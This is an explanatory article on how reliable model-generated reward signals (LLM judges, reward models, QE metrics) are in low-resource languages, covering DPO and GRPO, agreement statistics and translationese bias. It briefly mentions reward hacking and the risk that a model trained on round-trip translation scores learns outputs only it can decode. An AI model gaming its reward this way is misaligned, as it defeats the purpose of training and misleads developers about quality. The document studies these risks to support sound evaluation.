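# How reliable are model-generated reward signals in low-resource languages?

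## What is a model-generated reward signal, and when is one reliable?

A model-generated reward signal is a score or preference label produced by a language model and used in training to make preferred outputs more likely. Developers use these signals because human labels are slow and expensive to collect, and because many languages have hardly any annotators to hire.

Suppose a model writes two answers to a question in Swahili. A program puts the question and both answers into a prompt for a second model, which chooses the better answer. *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (2024), a study of preference training across languages, used a prompt of this kind, with instructions to choose the "preferred (least wrong)" output and four rules: the answer should be in the named language, respond to the request, make sense, and be grammatical and fluent. The program stores the pair with the chosen answer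 marked as better, and this record is called a preference label. Training then makes answers like the chosen one more likely and answers like the rejected one less likely, even if no Swahili speaker has read either.

The second model may misread the Swahili. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compares English and Swahili outputs from two proprietary models. Its automated judge classed "they're still learning" and "ni utoto tu" ("it is just childishness") as roughly the same in meaning, but a native annotator did not, because *utoto* is the harsher word. The judge and the annotator agreed on 95% of items overall. Whether the other 5% would matter in training depends largely on whether those errors are in the same direction.

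### Which languages count as low-resource

A low-resource language is one with little text or labelled data for training models, though studies disagree about how little. The usual reference is *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), which sorted almost 2,500 languages into six classes by the amount of unlabelled and labelled data available. It estimated unlabelled text by counting Wikipedia pages, and labelled datasets by counting entries in the catalogues of two data archives.

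| Class | Data available | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, Left-Behinds | virtually no text, labelled or not | Dahalo, Warlpiri, Bora | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1, Scraping-Bys | some unlabelled text, almost no labelled data | Cherokee, Fijian, Bhojpuri | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2, Hopefuls | a small set of labelled datasets | Zulu, Lao, Irish | 19 | 300 million |
| 3, Rising Stars | a strong web presence, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Ukrainian, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
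| 4, Underdogs | plenty of unlabelled text, less labelled data than class 5 | Russian, Vietnamese, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5, Winners | plenty of both | English, Spanish, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

Swahili sits in class 2. The counts are from 2020 and predate today's language models, but nothing has replaced them as a common yardstick.

The evidence on low-resource languages depends a good deal on which languages count as low-resource. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of 33 papers, includes classes 0 to 3, and 19 of the papers cover at least one language in those classes. Without class 3, the number falls to 13. The survey counts Romanian as low-resource, as does *LLM-as-a-Judge for Low-Resource Languages* (Creanga and Dinu, 2026), which reports that judgments by Gemini 2.5 Pro matched native speakers' annotations of Romanian administrative text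 up to 96% of the time. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) applies the label to Telugu and to Arabic, which has some 300 million speakers.

"Low-resource" can also refer to more than a lack of data. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) reviewed 150 papers and found definitions based on political and economic standing, the supply of speakers and experts, existing datasets and tools, and a community's say in what gets built. Languages in the same class can differ widely on all of these. Warlpiri in Australia and Numma-guhooni in Kenya are both in class 0, yet Warlpiri has four times as many speakers and some software of its own. A good result for Romanian is therefore weak evidence about Warlpiri, even if papers call both languages low-resource.

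### Judges, reward models and quality estimation

The second model in the Swahili case is an LLM judge, a general language model that a developer prompts to score one output or compare several. The *Jais 2* (2026) report, on a family of Arabic-centred open models, describes using a frontier language model as the judge. The developers had their own model answer a set of instructions, and the judge criticised the answers and supplied a preferred response. They combined the resulting preference pairs with others from public collections, for a total of more than 200,000. The judge can also be the model being trained. *CONGRAD* (2025) describes such self-rewarding loops, in which the model scores its own responses and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones form a preference pair.

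A reward model has a narrower job. It reads a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the standard recipe: collect pairs of responses in which a person or an automated labeller has marked one as better, then fit the numbers so that

$$P(y_1 \text{ better than } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

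where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula. A reward model can thus fit its training data perfectly while its scores for one prompt all sit far above its scores for another.

Quality estimation (QE) metrics, which come from machine translation, score a translation using only the source text and the translation itself. In *Show Your Work in Swahili*, Lundin, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to translate 8,500 English school mathematics problems into Swahili. They scored the results with a QE metric for African languages and kept an item only if the question and answer both scored above 0.65, which left about 2,300 training problems. They considered using the same metric as a training reward but decided against it because they feared reward hacking, in which the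 score rises but the quality does not. Instead, they based the language reward on character overlap with a Swahili reference solution.

### From a score to a training update

The simplest way to use a score is best-of-$n$, in which the model samples $n$ responses to a prompt and a program keeps the highest-scoring one, either to show to a user or to train on. *Llama 2* (2023) fine-tuned the model on these top-scoring responses, a method called rejection sampling. A larger $n$ makes the batch more likely to contain a strong response but also, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out, a poor one that the scorer overrates.

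Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no scores during training, only stored pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived its loss, the quantity that training drives down:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad s(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

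Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of stored pairs, $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ is the response labeled the winner, $y_l$ is the one labeled the loser, and $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}$ is an average over the set. The term $s(x,y)$ replaces a reward model's score and is computed from the language model's own probabilities. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under a frozen copy from before training. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to that copy. The loss falls when the winner's probability, relative to the frozen copy, rises more than the loser's.

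The update is also larger when the model ranks a pair in the opposite order from the label. This is sensible if the label is right, but if the judge mislabelled a pair that the model already ranked correctly, the larger update gives the wrong label more influence.

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), set out in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), works with fresh scores. For each prompt the model samples a group of $G$ responses (Lundin and colleagues used 8, *DeepSeekMath* 64), a scorer gives them rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and each response $i$ receives an advantage

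$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. Four responses with scores 2, 3, 3 and 4 get advantages of about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Division by the standard deviation has a side effect that matters for a weak scorer. Scores of 3.00, 3.00, 3.00 and 3.01 give the last response an advantage of about 1.7, so a difference that may be pure noise produces a full-sized push.

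### Four meanings of reliability

People who call a judge or a metric reliable can mean quite different things, and a signal may pass one test while failing another.

In the most obvious sense, a reward signal is reliable if its verdicts **match those of competent native speakers**. This assumes that speakers agree among themselves. Lundin and colleagues used one annotator from Kenya and one from Tanzania, and they warn that differences of dialect and style between the two make the ratings more subjective.

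**Consistency across languages** means that a model gives the same content the same verdict whether it appears in German or Telugu. Fu and Liu tested this with parallel questions and answers in up to about 20 languages per task.

**Stability** means that the verdict stays the same when the judge is called again or when the order of the two answers is swapped. A judge that always chose the first answer would give the same verdict on repeated calls but reverse it whenever the order was swapped.

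**Correct ranking within a prompt** means that better responses to a prompt get higher scores than worse ones. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) defines ranking accuracy as the share of test prompts on which the scorer places the truly best response above all the others. Malik and colleagues test reward models with one good response and three bad ones per prompt, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

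Training depends most on within-prompt ranking. If a judge scores every Swahili answer two points lower than an equally good English one, best-of-n still picks the same answer, because it compares Swahili answers only with other Swahili answers to the same prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's mean score, which removes the two-point penalty. More generally, Rafailov and colleagues show that in preference training, reward functions that differ only by a term that depends on the prompt produce the same preferences and lead to the same optimal model. This judge is very inconsistent across languages, but its penalty does not harm training. A judge that gave identical verdicts in all languages would pass a consistency test even if it always preferred the worse answer, and it would train the model to give worse answers.

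Absolute scores do matter, however, when a fixed threshold decides what enters the training data, as with the 0.65 cut-off for the Swahili mathematics problems. If the metric scored Swahili too low, good translations would be discarded. High ranking accuracy on a benchmark also doesn't guarantee a good model after training. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained models against different reward models and had the public compare the results. Among the top reward models of the time, higher scores on RewardBench, then the standard test, correlated with worse trained models. This may be because the responses in a benchmark are easier to tell apart than those a model produces in training.

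### Kappa and correlation

Raw percentage agreement flatters a judge when one verdict is much more common than the other. Kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance, given how often each verdict occurs. A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Cohen's kappa compares two raters, and Fleiss' kappa handles more.

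A judge can have high accuracy and a low kappa at the same time. Fu and Liu gave judges only correct answers to reading questions, in 11 languages, and treated each language as a separate rater. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers, yet its Fleiss' kappa across languages was 0.14. If 97.7% of all verdicts are "correct", two languages will agree about 95.4% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.14 corresponds to actual agreement of about 96.1%. The few answers rejected in one language had little overlap with those rejected in another. This inconsistency is real but small in absolute terms, so a low kappa should be read together with the share of each verdict.

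Numerical scores are usually compared using correlations, which run from −1 to 1. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks, so it measures only how well the two sets agree on the order of the items. Both can be calculated at the segment level, by comparing scores for individual items such as single translated sentences, or at the system level, by averaging each system's scores over many items and comparing the averages. Averaging cancels much of the item-by-item error. Training requires a metric that can tell apart two translations of the same sentence, and a metric can be poor at this even if it puts 20 translation systems in nearly the right order.

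Another weakness of correlations is that they rise with the spread of quality in the test set. Suppose a metric's score equals true quality plus an unrelated error with a standard deviation of 1. If true quality has a standard deviation of 3, because the test set mixes excellent translations with gibberish, the Pearson correlation is 0.95. If true quality has a standard deviation of 0.5, the correlation is only 0.45, even though the metric is just as accurate. Several samples from one model for one prompt usually vary little in quality, so a correlation from a mixed test set will tend to overstate how useful the metric is as a reward.

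### Random and systematic error

None of these statistics measures whether a judge's errors are random or systematic. If a judge flips one Swahili label in five at random, four pairs still train the model correctly for every one that doesn't, and the main effect is that training needs more pairs. But if a judge always misses the harsher tone of words like *utoto*, its labels will never penalise that tone, and a larger training set will repeat the mistake more often. A judge with 90% agreement and random errors could well be a safer source of labels than one with 95% agreement whose errors all favour the same kind of text.

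Averaging repeated calls to one judge reduces its random error but not its systematic error. A panel of different judges helps only to the extent that their errors differ, and models trained on similar data may well make the same errors. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), which ran 42 judges on material that included answers in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, states in its subtitle that consensus among language models is not alignment with humans.

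## Do LLM judges agree with native speakers in low-resource languages?

LLM judges agree closely with human raters in some low-resource settings but poorly in others. They tend to do well when they can work from English text or check an answer against a supplied document, and worse when they must rate open-ended answers without such help. Few studies include native speakers' ratings, and critics of LLM judges often cite a result that involves no human ratings.

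### Consistency across 25 languages

That result comes from the consistency test by Fu and Liu. They used five models from 2024 or earlier as judges: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Aya Expanse 32B, a model trained specifically for multilingual use. The items covered 25 languages and five tasks (reading questions, school mathematics, translation, summarisation and dialogue). Each task used the same content in every language it covered. An English prompt named the language and asked the judge for either a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" or a grade from 1 to 5.

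Fu and Liu report an average Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3 across languages and conclude that LLMs are not yet reliable evaluators of multilingual output. Their detailed results are lower, averaging 0.24 for the yes/no verdicts and 0.17 for the grades. GPT-4o was the most consistent judge overall, with yes/no kappas ranging from 0.17 on translation to 0.54 on summaries.

Verdicts were least consistent in low-resource languages. On reading questions, verdicts in Spanish and German agreed with those in English with kappas between 0.30 and 0.61. On mathematics, Llama 3.3's verdicts in Telugu and English agreed only at chance level, with a kappa of 0.002. The evidence on languages with very little data is limited. Only two of the 25 languages, Telugu and Swahili, fall below class 3 in Joshi and colleagues' scheme, and both appear only in the mathematics set, which has 250 problems.

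Larger models were not reliably more consistent. On translation, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 beat the 72-billion one. Aya's multilingual training brought no clear advantage. Prompting GPT-4o to explain each grade in a sentence or two helped a little, raising its kappa for grades on reading questions from 0.25 to 0.32.

Fu and Liu also propose an ensemble that takes the majority verdict of Llama, Qwen and Aya. They compare its kappa with that of the least consistent of the three models, and the ensemble's is nearly always higher. But it beats the most consistent model in only two of the ten combinations of task and verdict type. On yes/no verdicts in mathematics, for instance, the ensemble's kappa was 0.22 and Qwen's was 0.26. Voting helps developers who can't tell which judge is bad, but those who can identify the best judge will usually get more consistent verdicts by using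 it alone.

### What a kappa of 0.3 means

The test included only reference answers, so the only error it could detect was a judge rejecting a good answer. A judge that accepted everything would have scored perfectly. The test also had only one answer per item, so it did not measure whether judges rank better answers above worse ones.

The lack of bad answers affects kappa as well. Suppose that a judge rejects 3% of the answers in each of two languages, and that 1% of the answers are rejects in both. The judge then accepts 95% of the answers in both languages, so its verdicts match on 96% of items. Chance agreement is $0.97^2 + 0.03^2 = 0.9418$, which gives

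$$\kappa = \frac{0.96 - 0.9418}{1 - 0.9418} \approx 0.31$$

If the judge had instead accepted half of the answers in each language, the same kappa would have meant that its verdicts matched on only 66% of items. A judge with a kappa of about 0.3 can therefore be almost always consistent or often inconsistent.

To find out which applies here, one can work backwards. Chance agreement in Fleiss' kappa depends only on the overall share of each verdict, so the acceptance rate and the kappa together determine how often two languages agreed on average. For GPT-4o's yes/no verdicts the results are:

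| Task | Reference answers accepted | Fleiss' kappa | Average agreement between two languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions | 92% | 0.37 | 91% |
| Mathematics | 85% | 0.24 | 80% |
| Translation | 86% | 0.17 | 80% |
| Dialogue | 80% | 0.37 | 80% |
| Summaries | 66% | 0.54 | 79% |

Kappa is three times as high for summaries as for translations, but GPT-4o's judgments were consistent equally often on both tasks. The kappas differ because GPT-4o accepted answers at different rates on the two tasks.

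Even so, the inconsistency is too large to dismiss. On four of the five tasks, GPT-4o changed its verdict for about one item in five when the language changed. Llama 3.3 did much worse on mathematics, where it accepted only 64% of the correct answers. Its verdicts in two languages matched 59% of the time, compared with 54% expected by chance. An imbalance between accepted and rejected answers can't explain that result, nor can ambiguity, since mathematics answers are either right or wrong. The evidence from summaries is less clear, because GPT-4o gave the reference summaries an average grade of 3.1 out of 5, and some of them may have deserved low grades.

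### Judges that work from English

Two studies from August 2026 look much better for LLM judges. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a benchmark of 30 languages, had models translate English sentences into another language and then, in a separate request, back into English. Three small models (GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) scored from 1 to 5 how much of the original meaning survived the round trip. Three professional linguists then scored 300 of the same round trips under the same instructions.

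The judges agreed with the linguists about as closely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, as measured by the correlation between their mean scores. The correlation was 0.80 for high-resource languages, 0.77 for the middle group and 0.78 for low-resource languages, which in this sample were Tagalog, Assamese, Tigrinya and Dzongkha.

But the judges and the linguists, who were native speakers of English, only compared English sentences with each other and saw no Dzongkha. Burkert and colleagues chose this design because they considered LLM judges unreliable in low-resource languages, and they credit it for the steady correlation. They validated a way to score translations without reading the low-resource language. A poor translation can still score well if the model undoes its own mistake when translating back into English, and the score ignores style. A model trained on such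 a score could even learn to write translations that only it can decode.

The sample's wide spread of quality also favoured a high correlation. Burkert and colleagues drew equal numbers of items from four bands of the judges' scores, whereas most round trips in ordinary use score near the top. They describe this as a more stringent test, and it does show how judges handle bad translations. The judges' mean differed from the linguists' by 0.69 points on average, on a scale that spans only four points. An error of that size matters little when comparing an excellent translation with nonsense, but it could easily reverse the order of two similar translations by the same model.

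In *An Actionable Diagnosis of Multilingual, Multi-Agent Planning Failures*, Pahuja, Brokman and colleagues (2026) used a stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.8, to classify failures in systems where one language model turns a user's request into a plan and others carry it out. The judge sorted each failure into one of six categories, such as a plan that names the wrong entity or follows the wrong sequence of steps. Human annotators checked a sample of failures in seven languages, including Kyrgyz, Igbo and Yoruba, and confirmed 104 of the judge's 117 verdicts (89%), with a kappa of 0.86.

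This judge had a lot of help, as it received the request in English as well as in Igbo or Yoruba, along with the plan in English and the correct final answer. The annotators also saw the judge's verdict before giving their own, so they may have accepted a plausible category that they wouldn't have chosen independently. The 89% agreement is therefore probably higher than independent labelling would have given.

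Pahuja and colleagues report agreement by failure category, not by language. Annotators confirmed 25 of 30 verdicts that a plan followed the wrong steps, the lowest rate of any category. The judge placed about two-thirds of one model's failures in Igbo and Yoruba in this category, but only 13% of its failures in English. Agreement in Igbo and Yoruba may therefore be somewhat below the overall figure, although 30 verdicts are too few to be confident.

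Neither study contradicts Fu and Liu. Fu and Liu's judges were older than the 2026 judges and had a harder task, because they had to assess text in the target language without an English version of the answer.

### Ratings of text in the language itself

A direct test needs people who can read the language to rate the same text as the judge. The Romanian study by Creanga and Dinu comes close to this, with good results. Its judges assessed answers that a question-answering system had based on the administrative documents. For faithfulness, meaning whether an answer sticks to its source document, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best when it broke the task into small checks, which produced the 96% match with the annotators. For relevance to the question, ranking the answers against each other worked best, with 90%. Smaller models struggled with the harder reasoning.

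Romanian is one of the better-supported languages that researchers call low-resource, and a check against a document depends little on taste. Open-ended questions are harder to judge. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) compared human verdicts with those of a GPT-family judge on open-ended questions in ten Indian languages, all but Hindi in classes 1 to 3. According to *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, the survey of 33 papers, agreement dropped when the judge scored answers directly instead of comparing two, particularly in Bengali and Odia. Agreement was also lower for answers with culturally specific content. Bengali has more data than most of the ten languages, so data alone doesn't explain the pattern. The weakness in direct scoring matters most for methods such as GRPO, which usually rely on scores.

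Two 2026 studies tested LLM judges in Basque. In one, *Judging Instruction Responses in a Low-Resource Language*, Ponce, Gete and colleagues translated Just-Eval, a set of tests of response quality, and corrected the translations by hand. They added a category for whether a response is grammatical and stays in Basque. They describe the correlations between state-of-the-art models' ratings and human ratings as "fairly poor", and the models' ratings also correlated poorly with one another. They conclude that Basque needs purpose-built judges.

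Ponce and colleagues also measured how well the human raters agreed with each other, because people may not be dependable judges of fine differences in quality. The less the raters agree, the less closely any judge can match them. Suppose each person's rating equals the true quality plus random error, and two people's ratings correlate at 0.71, as the linguists' did in M-GATE. A perfect judge would then correlate with one person's ratings at only $\sqrt{0.71} \approx 0.84$. If two people's ratings correlated at 0.3, a perfect judge would reach only 0.55. A low correlation with people can therefore come partly from noise in their ratings. In M-GATE, a single judge and a single linguist correlated at about 0.65, not far below the correlation between two linguists. But noisy human ratings can't explain why the models in the Basque study disagreed with each other, so at least some of the unreliability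 there came from the models.

The second Basque study has a newer judge, but its human comparison is weaker because it relies on scores for the English originals. Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026), in *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, took 2,000 English responses that three people had scored and machine-translated them into Spanish and Basque. They then compared the judges' scores for each version with those human scores. GPT-5.2 had a correlation of 0.68 in English, 0.58 in Spanish and 0.61 in Basque. The correlation fell from 0.53 in English to 0.42 in Basque for Llama 3.1 70B, and from 0.57 to 0.44 for Cohere's Command A.

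GPT-5.2 was better in Basque and less affected by the change of language. It also did no worse in Basque than in Spanish, which suggests that much of its drop from English came from the translation step. When a translation spoils a good answer and the judge marks it down, this method counts the judge as wrong. However, the human scores don't measure the quality of the Basque, so a judge that can't tell good Basque from bad could still do well. Basque is also a borderline low-resource language. Zubiaga and colleagues call it low-resource because current open models cover it poorly, but Joshi and colleagues put it in class 4, and M-GATE places it in the middle group.

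The same experiments show why labels made by a model are a poor substitute for human ratings. Zubiaga and colleagues had a second test set, in which GPT-4o wrote each answer to deserve a particular score, and they treated that score as correct. When they trained a Basque-adapted 70-billion-parameter model on GPT-generated evaluations in all three languages, its Basque correlation with GPT-4o's intended scores rose from 0.75 to 0.83, but its correlation with the human scores fell from 0.42 to 0.34. An 8-billion-parameter version improved on both, though only from 0.21 to 0.31 on the human scores. A developer who checked the larger judge only against the synthetic set would have concluded that training improved it.

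Better test material is starting to appear. *Summarization Metrics for Spanish and Basque* (Barnes, Perez and colleagues, 2025) provides human judgments of 2,040 summaries in the two languages, which avoids borrowing ratings from English. The multilingual instruction task at WMT25, the main machine translation conference, covered more languages. According to the survey, models answered open-ended prompts in 20 languages, and people rated the answers in 16 of them. The LLM judges came from several model families, including GPT, Claude, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek. Coverage was still thinnest for the languages with the least data. Two of these, Maasai and Bhojpuri, appeared only in the translation part of the task.

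### Can newer judges read the language?

M-GATE also tests how well models released up to June 2026 detect grammatical errors. Professional linguists wrote sentences in each of the 30 languages, half of them with an error, and the models had to judge whether each sentence was correct. One Fijian sentence about eating fish uses *kana*, the form of "eat" that takes no object, where the grammar requires *kania*. Three of the five models that the linguists used to select sentences missed the error.

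Burkert and colleagues scored the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for guessing. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 0.36 across languages, with about 68% of its answers correct, and most models scored close to zero. They also accepted bad sentences more often than they flagged good ones.

These scores exaggerate the problem. The linguists kept only sentences that had fooled at least two of the five selection models, and the models would do much better on ordinary text. The test also can't rank languages by difficulty, since each has its own sentences. Most models did fairly well on the Kinyarwanda set and no better than chance on the Japanese and Polish ones, so the weakness is not confined to low-resource languages. Still, developers often tell judges to reward grammatical and fluent answers, and recent models can miss errors that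 trained native speakers consider indisputable.

Models are getting better at other tasks in low-resource languages. On M-GATE's harder translation items, scored from 0 to 1, the average for these languages rose from 0.33 among the oldest models tested, from 2024, to 0.51 among the newest, and the best recent models reached about 0.74. A model that understands a language better should usually judge it better too, so the figures for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 probably understate what current judges can do, though it is uncertain by how much. GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Opus 4.8 all had English versions to work from, so their good results don't show how well they would score an Igbo essay without one.

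### How often researchers check

Many researchers use judges in these languages without testing them first. The survey searched titles and abstracts in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-technology papers, as of November 2025 and found 650 papers that mentioned LLM judges or evaluators. Only 49 of these also contained a term such as "low-resource" or "multilingual". After a manual check, the survey kept the 33 that used a language model to evaluate outputs. This search misses papers that mention only the name of a language, so the true number is probably higher.

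Of the 33 papers, 23 compared the judge with human ratings or known correct labels in at least one language. Two tested only whether the judge was self-consistent, and eight did not check the judge. Three of those eight used judges on low-resource languages. One relied on GPT-4o alone to assess text in Nepali and justified the choice by citing earlier work on the model's language coverage. Another used three commercial models to score answers in Yoruba, and the third treated a judge's preferences as ground truth in 18 languages, including Telugu, Swahili and Yoruba.

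The survey's conclusion that researchers still validate judges mostly in English alone is broader than its own notes on individual papers support. It cites a judge of dialogue in five languages whose developers compared it with human ratings only in English, but it also lists several papers that checked the judge in every language they covered, including one on translation from Sinhala and Nepali. There is better support for the complaint that checks are often missing for the languages that most need them. No paper in the survey covered an Indigenous American or Pacific Island language, and ten of the 33 used GPT models as their only judges.

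The survey ends with a checklist for authors and reviewers. The checklist covers whether authors validated the judge in each language and named the languages where they did not, whether people rated at least a sample of the outputs, and how well those people know the language. Other items are the use of more than one judge, a comparison with simpler metrics, and statistical confidence estimates for each language.

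The last item is hard to satisfy because a sample that looks adequate overall can be tiny for any one language. If the 117 verdicts in the planning study had been spread evenly over its seven languages, each language would have had about 17. Fifteen confirmations out of 17 is 88%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 66% to 97%.

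## Which biases of LLM judges grow as a language's resources shrink?

As a language's resources shrink, LLM judges appear more likely to choose machine-translated wording over human wording and to give the same content higher scores. The evidence on position, length and self-preference biases is thinner and more mixed.

Random errors in a judge's labels largely cancel out in training, but a bias consistently pushes the model in one direction. If a judge picks the translated-sounding answer in 600 of 1,000 pairs of equally correct answers, translated wording is favored by 200 more labels than the alternative, and training pushes the model towards it.

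### Machine-translated wording

Translationese is wording typical of translated text rather than text composed in the language. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, tested how often judges choose it. They took human-written texts from Belebele, a reading-comprehension dataset, and made a second version of each by back-translation, using a model to translate it into another language and back. They grouped languages into three tiers using Joshi and colleagues' classes: high-resource (classes 4 and 5), middle (class 3) and low-resource (classes 0 to 2). Each tier had ten languages with 200 pairs each, and the low-resource tier included Guarani, Khmer and Zulu. The two versions of a text differed in length by at most 5%, so a preference for longer answers could not explain the result.

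The judge saw each pair in both orders. Zhang and colleagues then calculated bias severity:

$$S_{\text{bias}} = \frac{\text{pairs where the judge chose the machine version in both orders}}{\text{pairs where it chose the same version in both orders}}$$

If a judge is consistent on 150 pairs and picks the machine version in 60 of them, its severity is 0.4. GPT-4o's severity was minimal in high-resource languages and much higher in low-resource ones.

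Zhang and colleagues describe this as judges favouring machine translation, but their detailed results for open models support a weaker claim. In one version of the test, the machine text also contained an error of fact or logic, which makes choosing it harder to excuse. On open-ended answers from another dataset, Aya, a Qwen3 model not trained as a judge had an average severity of 0.09 in high-resource languages, 0.11 in the middle tier and 0.27 in low-resource languages. Yoruba had the highest figure, 0.47. A judge that could not read the language would have a severity of about 0.5, so Qwen3 was close to guessing in Yoruba, but it still chose the human version more often than not. At least part of the increase probably comes from judges losing the ability to tell the two versions apart. Resource tier does not explain all of the variation, since Nepali and Telugu, both low-resource, had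 severities of only 0.11 and 0.14.

Another weakness of the Belebele comparison is that its human versions outside English are mostly professional translations, so the test compares good translations with worse ones.

### Closeness to English and predictability

Zhang and colleagues propose two causes. One is that models represent other languages in an internal space shaped by English, and that judges favor text closer to English in that space. They measured closeness by comparing, at each layer, a model's internal representation of a text with its average representation of English text. The closer the machine version was to English relative to the human version, the more often the judge chose it.

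The other proposed cause is that machine-translated text is easy to predict from English. Zhang and colleagues gave a model the English translation of a text and measured how much the text's $T$ tokens (words or parts of words) surprised it on average:

$$\text{surprisal} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log\frac{1}{p_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model assigned to token $i$, given the English translation and the preceding tokens. The researchers divided the machine version's surprisal by the human version's. A ratio below 1 means the machine version is easier to predict. The ratios were lower in the pairs that the machine version won.

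The evidence for predictability is more coherent than the evidence for closeness to English, because an appendix to the study reports that relationship in the opposite direction and describes the measure differently. Back-translated text is likely to be both closer to English and easier to predict, so correlations alone can't separate the two causes. A training experiment by Zhang and colleagues helps somewhat. The severity of the bias was 0.42 when they trained a judge to isolate neither feature, 0.31 when it isolated only closeness to English, 0.28 when it isolated only predictability, and 0.15 when it isolated both. Each feature therefore seems to contribute separately to the bias. The study could not trace either to particular training data, because developers disclose little about it.

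### What a biased label teaches

One of the study's example pairs answers a Chinese question about the nutritional value of oil. Chinese is a high-resource language, but the mechanism is the same elsewhere. Both answers state that oil supplies fat, energy and essential fatty acids, and that people should limit their intake. The human answer uses the standard term for essential fatty acids, 必需脂肪酸. The machine version uses 必备脂肪酸, roughly "must-have fatty acids", and replaces the ordinary word for intake with 食量, which usually refers to a person's appetite.

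Suppose a judge picks the machine version in both orders. The program records it as the winner, and DPO raises its probability relative to the human answer. Since both answers state the same facts about nutrition, they differ only in wording, so the model learns to prefer the odd term to the standard one.

One such label does little, but a slight lean across many pairs can have a large effect. Suppose the judge picks translated wording with probability $p$ whenever two answers are otherwise equal. DPO's loss is lowest when $\sigma(s_{\text{translated}} - s_{\text{native}}) = p$. Solving for the model's own probabilities gives

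$$\frac{\text{odds of translated wording after training}}{\text{odds before training}} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $p = 0.6$ and the common setting $\beta = 0.1$, the odds rise 58-fold. Real training usually stops well short of that, but it moves in the same direction. With $p = 0.47$, Qwen3's severity in Yoruba, the odds would fall by about two-thirds. These labels would still discourage translated wording, but far less strongly than labels from a judge that reliably recognised it.

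### Reducing translationese bias

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, DIBJudge, splits the judge's input into two internal representations. The judge bases its verdict on one of them. The other acts as a sink for closeness to English and predictability, and plays no part after training. The training loss has four terms, with weights $a$, $b$ and $c$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + a\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{compress}} + b\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{bias}} + c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{disc}}$$

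The task term trains the judge to give correct verdicts. The compression term limits how much information reaches the judge, which is the "information bottleneck" of the title. The bias term trains the sink to capture the two unwanted features. The last term penalises correlation between the sink and the representation the judge uses.

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, DIBJudge cut bias severity by an average of 80% on Belebele, 56% on Aya and 75% on XL-Sum, a set of news summaries. Accuracy did not fall. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 91.4% on M-RewardBench, a multilingual test of preference judgments, compared with 88.6% for a judge built from the same base model and training data.

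Zhang and colleagues report the strongest improvements in low-resource languages, but their results for machine texts with added errors show the opposite in relative terms:

| Test set | High-resource | Middle | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele | 0.074 → 0.012 (−84%) | 0.085 → 0.013 (−85%) | 0.117 → 0.097 (−17%) |
| Aya | 0.103 → 0.043 (−58%) | 0.138 → 0.055 (−60%) | 0.266 → 0.164 (−38%) |
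| XL-Sum | 0.086 → 0.022 (−74%) | 0.123 → 0.012 (−90%) | 0.168 → 0.069 (−59%) |

Each cell shows severity after ordinary fine-tuning and then with DIBJudge. On Belebele, the bias was 1.6 times as severe in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones after ordinary fine-tuning, and eight times as severe with DIBJudge. DIBJudge reduces the bias everywhere, but it helps least in low-resource languages, where the bias is worst. This may be because it relies on machine translation and on a model's own probabilities, both of which are less accurate in those languages.

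### Higher scores for the same content

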